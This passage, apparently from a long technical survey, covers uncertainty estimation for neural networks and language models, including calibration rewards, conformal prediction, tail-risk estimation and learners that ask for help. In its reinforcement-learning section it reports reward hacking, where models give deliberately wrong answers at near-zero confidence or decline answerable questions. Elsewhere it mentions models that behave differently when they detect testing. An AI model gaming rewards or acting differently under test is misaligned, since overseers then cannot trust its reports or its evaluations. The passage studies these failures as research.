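Sampling can also miss uncertainty. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and a different one 10% of the time, ten samples will all agree in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of cases, and the estimated entropy will be zero. More samples would help but take more computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates the entropy with Bayesian methods and reports the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

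The most serious failure is a wrong answer that the model gives consistently, because drawing more samples cannot expose it. A model that has learned a common misconception may give the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, with an entropy of zero, just as it might with a right answer. Farquhar and colleagues do not aim to detect such errors, systematic failures of reasoning, or cases where training has taught a model to mislead its users. The five networks that all sort tanks by brightness have the same problem.

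They argue that many of the mistakes must have been arbitrary, because the score predicted mistakes so well. But they tested models from 2023 and didn't let them consult the passages that contained the answers. The share of arbitrary mistakes could be quite different in newer models, or in models that can search for information.

### Reading uncertainty from activations

Sampling ten answers to every question is too slow or expensive for many uses. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, replace this sampling with a probe, a small classifier that predicts from one answer whether the semantic entropy would be high. The probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing the text.

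To train the probe, a program asks the model a large set of questions. For each question, it records the activations at one layer and one token position, samples ten answers, calculates their semantic entropy, and labels the entropy high or low. A logistic regression then learns to predict the label from the activations. Training doesn't require the correct answers to the questions, so any suitable set of questions works.

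Preparing the probe takes most of the computation. With 2,000 training questions, the program would generate 20,000 sampled answers, as many as applying semantic entropy directly to 2,000 user questions would take. After that, each use of the probe takes almost no extra computation. Probes can also use the activations at the last token of the question, so a learner could decide to ask for help before it writes anything.

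A developer could instead train a probe directly on whether answers are right. Such a probe can in principle detect consistent errors, because its training labels come from the true answers, but it may learn patterns that apply only to its training questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that a similar classifier performed worse when it was trained and tested on questions from different sources. Kossen and colleagues found that probes for semantic entropy transferred better to new tasks than probes for accuracy.

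Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about meaning is a property of the model and so should be easier to find in its activations than truth, which depends on the outside world. Their probes were less accurate than the sampling method they approximate. They also share its main weakness, because when the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, that question is labelled as low entropy in the training data.

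### Asking the model for its confidence

A user can also ask a language model to state its confidence. This takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model, including those whose token probabilities are unavailable. However, the model generates the number like any other text, and ordinary training doesn't tie it to how often the model is right. Gillis and Trappenberg say these estimates take little computation but are fragile, and that their calibration gets worse under distribution shift and with prompts designed to mislead.

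A more elaborate version, P(True), samples several answers, shows them to the model along with its best answer, and prompts it to say whether the best answer is true. The score is the probability of the token for "true". In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, it ranked 69.8% of the pairs correctly, well below semantic entropy, although it needs as many samples. It seemed to improve with model size, so the comparison could differ for today's much larger models.

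Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before answering, complicate uncertainty estimation. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for a correct final answer and zero for anything else. This reward does not distinguish a lucky guess from a well-founded answer, or an admission of ignorance from a mistake.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the result in a 7-billion-parameter model using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the training questions so that the model would often lack evidence it needed, then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets. The ranking columns use the same scale as before.

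| Training and signal | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Ranking, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | Ranking, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 53% | 0.54 | 40% | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 37% | 0.50 | 46% | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, token probability | 36% | 0.72 | 42% | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 7% | 0.66 | 24% | 0.58 |
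| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 3% | 0.69 | 21% | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model answered 63% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 37% and a ranking score of exactly 0.50. A model with this accuracy would get the same scores by claiming 100% confidence in every answer, so the stated confidence was useless for deciding when to ask for help.

Damani and colleagues judge the token probabilities to be poor as well. They explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens are almost certain when it writes the answer out. But the token probabilities have the best ranking score on HotpotQA, 0.72, though this advantage mostly disappeared on the other question sets. The HotpotQA result resembles the one for chat models, where the probabilities were much too high but still separated right answers from wrong ones.

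### Rewarding calibrated confidence

The last row of the table comes from a model that Damani and colleagues trained with a different reward. The model states a confidence q after its answer and receives

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². An answer that is more likely to be right therefore has a higher expected reward, provided that the model reports its confidence accurately. Training with this reward left accuracy on HotpotQA almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 63.0%, and cut the calibration error to 3%. The error on the other question sets was still 21%, so the calibration transferred only partly.

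Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that some reward functions encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. The model can earn the full reward for accurate confidence by giving a nonsense answer and stating a confidence near zero.

Suppose the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. The next table compares the expected reward for giving that answer and honestly reporting a confidence of 0.4 with the reward for making a deliberate mistake.

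| Reward | Best answer | Deliberate mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score only | −0.24 | 0 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | −0.08 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.27 | 0 |

The deliberate mistake earns a higher reward in three of the five rows. With the logarithmic score, which penalises false certainty without limit, it does so whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Tan and colleagues found that models learn to exploit such rewards on some questions in practical datasets, while rewards that meet their mathematical conditions were resistant to such exploitation. If the reward counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the model can also earn the reward by declining questions it could have answered.

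Their analysis also gives a way to make a model more cautious. Adding the Brier score to the correctness reward penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If the true probability is 0.7, stating either 0.9 or 0.5 reduces the expected reward by 0.04. Another reward in their study gives q, the stated probability, for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. With this reward, stating 0.9 reduces the expected reward by 0.13, while stating 0.5 reduces it by only 0.05. In their experiments, rewards that penalized overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less confident models. Such a reward suits a learner whose mistakes are serious, although the learner would ask for help more often than necessary.

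Most of this evidence comes from models and tasks much smaller than those at the frontier, and the tasks use only questions whose answers a program can check. Researchers are still refining the method. *RL-ARC* (2026), for example, uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the number it gives with its answer. Rewards of this kind teach a model only about the questions it sees in training, so researchers still need to test it under distribution shift.

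### Ensembles of small added matrices

A developer who can't train five language models may still be able to train five small additions to one model. The usual method, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while thin matrices of 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many.

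To build an ensemble, the developer trains several such additions from different random starting values, runs the model once with each, and measures how much the predictions disagree. Five additions increase the memory for that matrix by only about 2%. In a Bayesian alternative, the developer trains one addition and then fits a Gaussian to its plausible weights, as in the last-layer Laplace approximation. The program can draw several sets of weights from the Gaussian and compare their predictions.

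Both methods reduce training computation and memory use, but not the computation needed to run the model, since every member or sample needs its own pass through the full model. They also capture only part of the uncertainty. All the members share the original weights, so if the base model learned a false fact, the small additions probably won't correct it, and the members will all reproduce it. Disagreement between members mainly reflects how well the data used to train the additions determine the additions' weights.

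Even that disagreement may be too small to be useful, as it was in some tests of BatchEnsemble. Gillis and Trappenberg say it is an open question whether differences confined to a network's last layer can replace those of a full ensemble. The same question applies to small additions spread throughout the network.

| Method | Extra work per answer | Access needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
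| Token probability | None | Token probabilities | Overconfident after chat tuning, and mixes wording with meaning |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens | Text only | Often overconfident without special training |
| P(True) | About 10 generations and one question | Token probabilities | Less accurate than semantic entropy in tests |
| Semantic entropy | 10 generations and 18 to 90 checks of meaning | Text only | Consistent errors |
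| Semantic entropy probe | Almost none | Activations | Consistent errors, and less accurate than sampling |
| Five LoRA members | 4 more passes through the model | Weights | Errors shared through the original weights |

The number of meaning checks depends on how many of the answers agree. If all ten agree, the program compares the other nine with the first, in both directions, but if all ten differ, it has to compare all 45 pairs.

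### Ambiguous questions

A model's sampled answers may disagree because it doesn't know the answer or because the question is ambiguous. If a user asks who won the national championship without naming the sport, a model might name a tennis player in seven answers and a golfer in three. The semantic entropy is again 0.88 bits, but both answers could be correct. Farquhar and colleagues don't try to separate ambiguity from ignorance, although the two call for different responses. The user can say which sport they meant, but probably can't supply a fact that the model doesn't have.

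In *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) look for ambiguous questions by having the model rewrite each question to be more specific. If the average token entropy is much lower for the rewritten question than for the original, the missing detail probably mattered, and they label the question ambiguous. They then train the model on these examples to ask for clarification.

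In one of their tests, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1,382 examples chosen mainly in this way scored 83.5 out of 100 at recognising ambiguous questions. The same model scored 76.4 after training on all 10,036 examples with human labels, and zero when simply told to answer. However, the method can miss ambiguity when the model lacks relevant information. A model that has information about only one national championship will not identify the question as ambiguous.

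### Long answers and agents

A long answer can be right in most places and wrong in one, so a single uncertainty score for the whole text isn't very helpful. Farquhar and colleagues break the text into separate factual claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times, and they calculate the semantic entropy of those answers together with the claim. The claim's uncertainty is the average entropy across its questions.

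They tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people and checked 150 claims by hand. Semantic entropy detected false claims better overall than asking the model directly or using a version of P(True). P(True) did slightly better only after the program had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims. The method takes a lot of computation. Each biography contained about seven of these claims, so with two questions per claim, checking one biography would require about 42 further answers, and the program would also have to write the questions and compare the answers.

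Training can reduce this work. In a 2026 method described by Tan and colleagues, the model states its confidence after every sentence and earns a reward based on whether a judge finds that sentence correct. The trained model uses only a few extra tokens per sentence, but training requires a judge that can recognise errors.

Uncertainty is even harder to estimate for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the whole task has only a 36% chance of succeeding. Real errors are seldom independent, because one wrong assumption at the start can make every later step wrong. Plaut and colleagues note that such tasks may require combining uncertainty across several responses, which their study didn't attempt.

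Token probabilities are also less relevant to an agent's actions. They measure how likely the model is to write a command, and a command that deletes the wrong folder may be entirely predictable from the preceding text. One alternative is to train the agent's stated confidence directly. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this with a reward that is highest when the agent is confident and right, and lowest when it is confident and wrong. That reward still depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on whether each step toward it was safe. Telling agents that they may quit can also make them safer, and it requires no confidence score.

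### How much current models abstain

Newer models don't always abstain more than older ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions that it must answer from memory. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net accuracy score is slightly lower. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 is more likely than recent Claude models to follow instructions to assert something false when the harm seems low. Developers who rely on a model's stated confidence should therefore check whether instructions in the prompt can change it.

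Whether a model should abstain less depends on how harmful its mistakes are. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20, and another gets 65 right and 26 wrong and declines nine. The second scores higher if only right answers count. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first leads by 40 to 39, and if each loses two points, it leads by 20 to 13. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because training and evaluation usually reward a guess more than an admission of uncertainty. Developers who compare models by counting right answers will tend to prefer the second model, even for uses where the first would be safer.

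## Choosing and testing a threshold

A developer turns a confidence score into a rule by picking a threshold. The learner acts when its confidence is above the threshold, and otherwise asks or abstains. Coverage is the share of cases in which it acts, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 held-out cases wrong, and the developer works out what would have happened at several thresholds.

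| Confidence needed to act | Cases answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.70 | 900 | 50 | 90% | 5.6% |
| 0.90 | 750 | 20 | 75% | 2.7% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 8 | 60% | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 40% | 0.5% |

The risk falls because the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence cases. If confidence had nothing to do with being right, the risk would stay near 10% at every threshold.

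The risk estimate in the last row is based on only two errors, so the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.8%. A developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best-looking one should measure its risk on new cases, because some of its advantage is probably luck.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that the learner's answer is wrong, L the cost of an error and c the cost of asking. Acting has an expected cost of p × L, so the learner should act when

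p × L < c, or equivalently p < c/L.

If asking a question has a loss of 1 and making an error has a loss of 20, the learner should act without asking when the chance of error is below 5%. For a calibrated classifier, that means a confidence above 0.95. The total losses for the 1,000 cases are consistent with this threshold.

| Confidence needed to act | Questions | Total cost if an error costs 20 | Total cost if an error costs 1,000 |
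|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 1,100 | 50,100 |
| 0.90 | 250 | 650 | 20,250 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 560 | 8,400 |
| 0.99 | 600 | 640 | 2,600 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If an error is 1,000 times as bad as asking for help, the learner should act only when its chance of error is below 0.1%. Even its most confident answers are wrong 0.5% of the time, so it should ask about everything. Changing the threshold cannot fix this. The developer would need a more accurate classifier or a score that better separates correct answers from errors.

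The formula assumes that the person asked is always right. If the person is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.4, and the learner should act when its chance of error is below 7%. Some errors are worse than others. If missing a retinal disease is 200 times as bad as asking a doctor, the program should ask whenever the chance of disease is above 0.5%.

The formula also works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If answers given at 96% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the learner will act on them at an expected cost of 0.2 × 20 = 4, when asking would have cost 1. A developer can recalibrate the confidence first or choose the threshold by adding up the costs on held-out cases, as in the table. The second method works even with badly calibrated scores, provided they rank right answers above wrong ones.

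### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a cutoff with a guarantee that holds for any network, however poor its score. The program returns a list of classes instead of a single answer, and the guarantee is about how often the list contains the right one.

Suppose a developer has 99 labelled examples that the network never saw in training and wants the list to miss the right class at most 10% of the time. For each example, the program computes a score of one minus the probability the network gave the correct class, so a high score means the network did badly. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.8, the program lists every class with a probability of at least 0.2 for each new input.

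If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cutoff, so the list contains the right class with a probability of at least 90%. With n examples and an error target α, the program uses the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.

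The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 examples as well as over new inputs. For any one set, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, or about one point with 999 examples. Very small error targets need many more examples. For a target of one in 10,000, the formula gives a usable cutoff only with at least 9,999.

A cautious learner could act when the list contains one class and ask otherwise, but the 10% limit applies to the error rate across all lists. Suppose that 50 of 100 lists contain one class and eight of those are wrong, while two of the longer lists miss the right class. The overall error rate is 10%, but the learner is wrong in 16% of the cases where it acts.

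The average can also hide large differences between inputs. Hofman and colleagues checked this on images that several people had labelled, which let them estimate how likely each label was for each image. They ran four versions of conformal prediction with a 90% target.

| Images | Lists containing the right label | Images for which the list met the 90% target | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|
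| Mouse bone under a microscope | 90% | 74% to 79% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| MRI scans | 86% to 92% | 72% to 81% | 1.7 to 1.8 |
| Artificial coloured shapes | 89% to 90% | 61% to 64% | 1.9 |

The method roughly met its target on average, but the list fell short for between a fifth and two fifths of the images. A learner could therefore meet its overall target while regularly failing on one kind of patient or kitchen.

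### When new cases come from elsewhere

The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A work surface with a vase on it isn't exchangeable with 99 work surfaces that have none. Rudner and Toner warn that users often can't detect when this assumption fails, and that it would fail in every application they discuss as needing better uncertainty estimates.

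Weighted conformal prediction, introduced by Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues in 2019, adapts the method to some kinds of shift by giving more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new inputs. If night-time photographs make up 10% of the held-out set but 50% of the pictures in use, each one gets a weight of 5 and each daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.56. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the shift hasn't changed which label belongs to which picture. But 100 examples weighted this way give only about as much precision as 36 equally weighted ones, and weighting can't correct for the shift if the held-out set has no night-time photographs.

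Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs no description of the shift, but it must be given the right answer after each case. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.01, the program lowers its working error rate by 0.009 after each miss, which tends to make later lists longer, and raises it by 0.001 after each success. These adjustments balance when one case in ten is a miss. Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run share of misses approaches the target however the data change. With these settings, the share is within one percentage point of the target after 10,000 cases.

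That is a strong result for forecasting, where the outcome of every prediction is soon known, but it is less useful for a robot near a vase. If the working error rate is 0.1 when a shift begins, the program can miss 12 times in a row before the rate falls below zero and the list includes every option. The learner also gets no feedback when nobody discovers the right answer.

A jump in uncertainty can sometimes reveal a shift in the data before any labels arrive. Hofman and colleagues tracked the uncertainty of an adaptive random forest, a non-neural model that keeps learning as data come in. When the inputs abruptly moved to a new region, the model's epistemic uncertainty rose sharply, then fell as it learned the region. Its aleatoric uncertainty stayed high because the labels there were noisier. This was only a demonstration, and it relied on the model treating the new inputs as unfamiliar.

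### What each test measures

Developers use several tests to compare scores, and a score can pass one and fail another.

| Test | What it measures | What a developer can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | The gap between stated confidence and accuracy | Deciding whether confidence can go straight into the cost formula |
| Ranking score | How often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | Deciding whether a threshold could separate them |
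| Selective risk | The error rate among answers at a given coverage | Predicting how one threshold will perform |
| Detection score | How often an unfamiliar input gets more uncertainty than a familiar one | Deciding whether the learner is likely to hold back on new kinds of input |

Cubing every confidence, for example, turns 0.9 into 0.73 and ruins the calibration, but leaves the ranking unchanged. The earlier program that outputs "50%" for every retinal scan is perfectly calibrated but has a ranking score of only 0.5.

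Detection scores need particular care because they are averages over pairs of inputs, and accidents may come from the exceptions. Valdenegro-Toro describes a network trained on handwritten digits that, even with dropout sampling, gave very low uncertainty to some pictures of clothing.

The choice of threshold also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose they make up one input in 1,000, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of familiar inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 4,995. More than 98% of the questions sent to a person would then be about familiar inputs, and that person might soon stop paying attention.

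### Whether one method wins

No method ranked first in every comparison in Hofman and colleagues' 2026 benchmark. The next table compares the plain network and a deep ensemble with three credal methods, which represent uncertainty as a set of probability distributions. The credal wrapper uses the range of probabilities that an ensemble's members give. The credal Bayesian method combines several Bayesian networks, and the relative-likelihood method collects networks that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one. "Near" and "far" again refer to the two kinds of unfamiliar images.

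| Method | Rejecting mistakes, ImageNet | Near, ImageNet | Far, ImageNet | Rejecting mistakes, CIFAR-10 | Near, CIFAR-10 | Far, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| Credal Bayesian | 0.934 | 0.800 | 0.823 | 0.988 | 0.872 | 0.898 |
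| Relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.996 | 0.917 | 0.951 |

The credal wrapper has the best or joint best score in four of the six columns. On ImageNet, the ensemble is better than the wrapper at rejecting mistakes, and the relative-likelihood method is slightly better at detecting unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. The credal Bayesian method does well on ImageNet but is no better than the plain network on CIFAR-10. The ensemble scores 0.935 at rejecting mistakes and the plain network scores 0.927, so the ensemble makes about 11% fewer errors, averaged over all rejection rates.

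Label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly below full certainty, shows how much a method's performance can depend on the test. It was the best method for choosing training examples on both tabular datasets in the benchmark when combined with a rule that requests labels for the inputs whose top two class probabilities are closest. But on CIFAR-10 it did much worse than the plain network at both rejecting mistakes and detecting unfamiliar images.

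The benchmark's three main tasks don't include calibration error, but a separate test gives some idea of whether the credal methods' stated ranges can be taken literally. Hofman and colleagues checked whether the set of distributions predicted for each mouse-bone image contained the actual split of human labels. The sets from the credal wrapper, the relative-likelihood method and a third credal ensemble each contained it for fewer than 5% of images. A developer could use these methods' uncertainty scores to rank inputs but shouldn't treat the ranges as guarantees.

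### What a clean test record can prove

For disasters, the tolerable error rate may be far below anything in these tables. Suppose a learner passes n independent trials without an error. If its true error rate were p, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a learner gives n answers in testing without an error, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 3/n. Showing that the rate is at most 1% takes about 300 error-free answers, and showing that it is at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one answer is wrong, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000. A learner that answers only 60% of cases would need 50,000 cases to produce 30,000 answers.

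A failure rate of one in 10,000 may still be far too high. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* notes that people query language models billions of times a day. At a billion queries a day, that rate would mean 100,000 failures daily. Supporting a limit of one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure, and a reliable way to recognise a failure in each trial.

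The trials must also resemble real use, so distribution shift undermines this calculation in the same way as it undermines the conformal guarantee. More trials won't help if a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in tests.

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by making the rare event more common and then correcting the estimate for that change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this by building unsafe versions of the model. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and an unsafe version gives one once in ten. A thousand samples from the unsafe version contain about 100 harmful answers. If each of these is 1,000 times less likely under the real model, it counts as a thousandth of a failure, and the estimate is 0.1/1,000, or one in 10,000. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative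 Unalignment* (2026), this approach needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing at probabilities of about that size. However, the estimate leaves out any kind of failure that the unsafe version never produces.

### Estimating a failure nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding an input that causes one, an idea it sets out in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. A second program, the catastrophe detector, marks each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or not. The model and the detector together form one larger network, and the goal is to calculate from its weights how often it outputs "catastrophic" for a given distribution of inputs.

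Calculating the probability of failure could help when failures are too rare to find by random testing. Suppose a network adds up 25 independent inputs, each with a standard normal distribution, and fails if the total exceeds 30. The total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so failure requires a total more than six standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion. We can calculate this in one line, whereas a million random trials would almost certainly produce no failures.

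For a deeper network, the program starts with the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of each layer's values in turn. The simplest version treats every layer's values as Gaussian and tracks only their means and covariances. This can make estimates of tail probabilities very inaccurate. For example, if a standard normal value passes through a ReLU, the result exceeds 3 with a probability of 0.00135. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as that result gives a probability of 0.000004, about 300 times too low.

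Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) improve on this in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* by also tracking higher-order cumulants, numbers that describe how a distribution departs from a Gaussian. They tested the method on networks with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, estimating how often a unit in the last hidden layer exceeded 3. With as much computation as 5,695 random trials would take, the method estimated the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 with an error under 30%. Ordinary sampling with that many trials would find no event that rare about 99% of the time.

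These networks were untrained, and their inputs were Gaussian noise. Wu and colleagues say that the method has good guarantees only for random networks. Its advantage over sampling also shrank with depth. For estimating average outputs, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

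A public competition has also shown that depth makes estimation hard. In the first phase, entrants estimated the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, which ARC hopes to replace. For the second phase, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and cut them to 16 layers, partly to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

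ARC's earlier work made less progress on trained language models. *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* describes one method that collects the token scores from n inputs, splits each list of scores into two parts and recombines the parts in every possible pair. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce a rare token that none of the original inputs did. The method assumes the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling did better in tests on single-token outputs, according to *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*.

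Assuming that features are independent can lead an estimator to greatly underestimate the probability of dangerous behaviour. ARC describes a catastrophe that requires 20 features to be active at once, each with a probability of 1/100. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if a single cause activates all 20, such as the model detecting that a test is over, the probability could be as high as 1/100. An estimator therefore has to account for any structure that training has put into the weights.

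The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes recording that structure as it forms during training, because someone could in principle scramble finished weights so thoroughly that no fast program could analyse them. It acknowledges that researchers don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this step. ARC also lacks a reliable catastrophe detector and a worked-out method for handling real-world inputs, whose distribution has no formula. Exact answers are intractable in general, for the same reason that computing the boundary is, but ARC argues that rough estimates would be enough, because a model that deliberately causes harm when it can should have a much higher failure probability than one that could cause harm only by accident.

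If the method worked, developers could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a disaster, even one that had never occurred in training or testing. Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he adds that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

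## Learners that ask, abstain or stop

Testing a threshold shows only how a learner behaves on cases like those in the test. Theorists have tried to design learners that are guaranteed to ask, abstain or stop in time, but each guarantee depends on something the learner must know or be able to measure from the start.

### Knowing what it knows

Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced a particularly strict guarantee in 2008, called "knows what it knows" or KWIK. In the simplest version, the learner must never give a wrong answer. It may say "I don't know" instead and receive the right answer, but only up to a fixed number of times.

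The simplest KWIK learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. For each input, it computes each remaining hypothesis's prediction. If the predictions all agree, it gives that answer, which must be right because the true hypothesis is still on the list. If they disagree, it asks for the correct answer and removes every hypothesis that predicted wrongly. Each request removes at least one hypothesis and the true one is never removed, so a list of H hypotheses leads to at most H − 1 requests.

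Suppose the coffee robot can safely reach past a vase that stands at least d centimetres from the mug, where d is a whole number from 1 to 100. If d is 100 and the robot meets vases at 1, 2, 3 centimetres and so on, each answer removes only one hypothesis about d, and the robot asks 99 times. If the first vase stands at 50 centimetres, one answer removes half the hypotheses. A robot that followed the majority of the remaining hypotheses instead of asking would make at most six mistakes, because each mistake removes at least half of them, but it could break six vases.

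A limited number of requests can also be enough for some infinite sets of hypotheses. If the answer is a weighted sum of n inputs with no noise, a learner needs at most n requests. For example, once told that (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 4, it can work out that (2, 5) gives 26.

The method doesn't work for neural networks. They have so many possible weight settings that the limit of H − 1 requests is too high to be useful, and a program can't check whether all the settings that fit the data agree. Some of those settings would disagree about almost any new input, as with the contorted curves described earlier, so the learner would keep asking. A single wrong label could also remove the true hypothesis from the list. An ensemble is a practical substitute, but it checks only a few of the hypotheses that fit the data.

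Other researchers use Bayesian inference to decide when to ask, giving each hypothesis a probability instead of ruling it out. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that this is difficult because the prior must include the true model of the world, or a good approximation to it, and the program must be able to compute or approximate the posterior. A finite list of possible worlds meets both requirements but is often unrealistic.

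### Extending a safe region

Safe Bayesian optimisation keeps inference manageable by adjusting only a few settings. Yanan Sui and colleagues proposed a well-known version, SafeOpt, in 2015. An engineer supplies at least one combination of settings known to be safe and a limit on how quickly safety can change between combinations. The program fits a Gaussian process to its measurements, which gives upper and lower bounds on the safety margin for each combination. It then tries only combinations that the lower bounds show to be safe.

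Suppose a robot arm's safety margin is 2 minus its speed in metres per second, so any speed above 2 is unsafe. The program doesn't have this formula, but it can measure the margin to within 0.2, and the engineer has specified that the margin changes by at most 2 for each metre per second.

| Speed tried | Measured margin | Lower bound | Highest speed now shown to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
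| 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.75 |

In the first row, the margin is at least 0.8 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of speed, so the boundary is at least 0.8/2 = 0.4 away. The uncertainty estimate therefore gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. This boundary separates safe settings from unsafe ones in the real world, unlike the boundary a classifier learns.

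The program halves the remaining gap at each step and approaches a speed of 1.8. It stops short of 2 because of the measurement error, and more precise measurements would bring it closer. But if the engineer had wrongly said that the margin changes by at most 0.5 per unit, speeds up to 2.6 would have seemed safe after the first measurement, and the second trial could have caused an accident.

Researchers have used this approach to tune the controllers of small drones. It suits problems with a few settings and a measurable safety margin. It is much harder to apply if the only feedback is whether an accident happened. The program also can't reach a second safe region if it would have to cross an unsafe one.

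### Heaven or Hell

A learner that knows of no safe action and has nobody to ask has to gamble. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other leads to a state that gives 0 forever. The learner can't tell which action is which and can't reverse its choice, so no rule for choosing does better than a coin toss.

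Most learning theory assumes that every mistake can be repaired, for instance because the learner is periodically reset. Another way to avoid the problem of irreparable mistakes is to judge a learner only by how well it does from its current state. Under that standard, a learner trapped where all its remaining actions are equally bad gets a perfect score.

Plaut and colleagues compare the learner with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path. Regret is the difference between their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner goes to Hell, the regret grows by 1 at every later step.

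### Learning with a mentor

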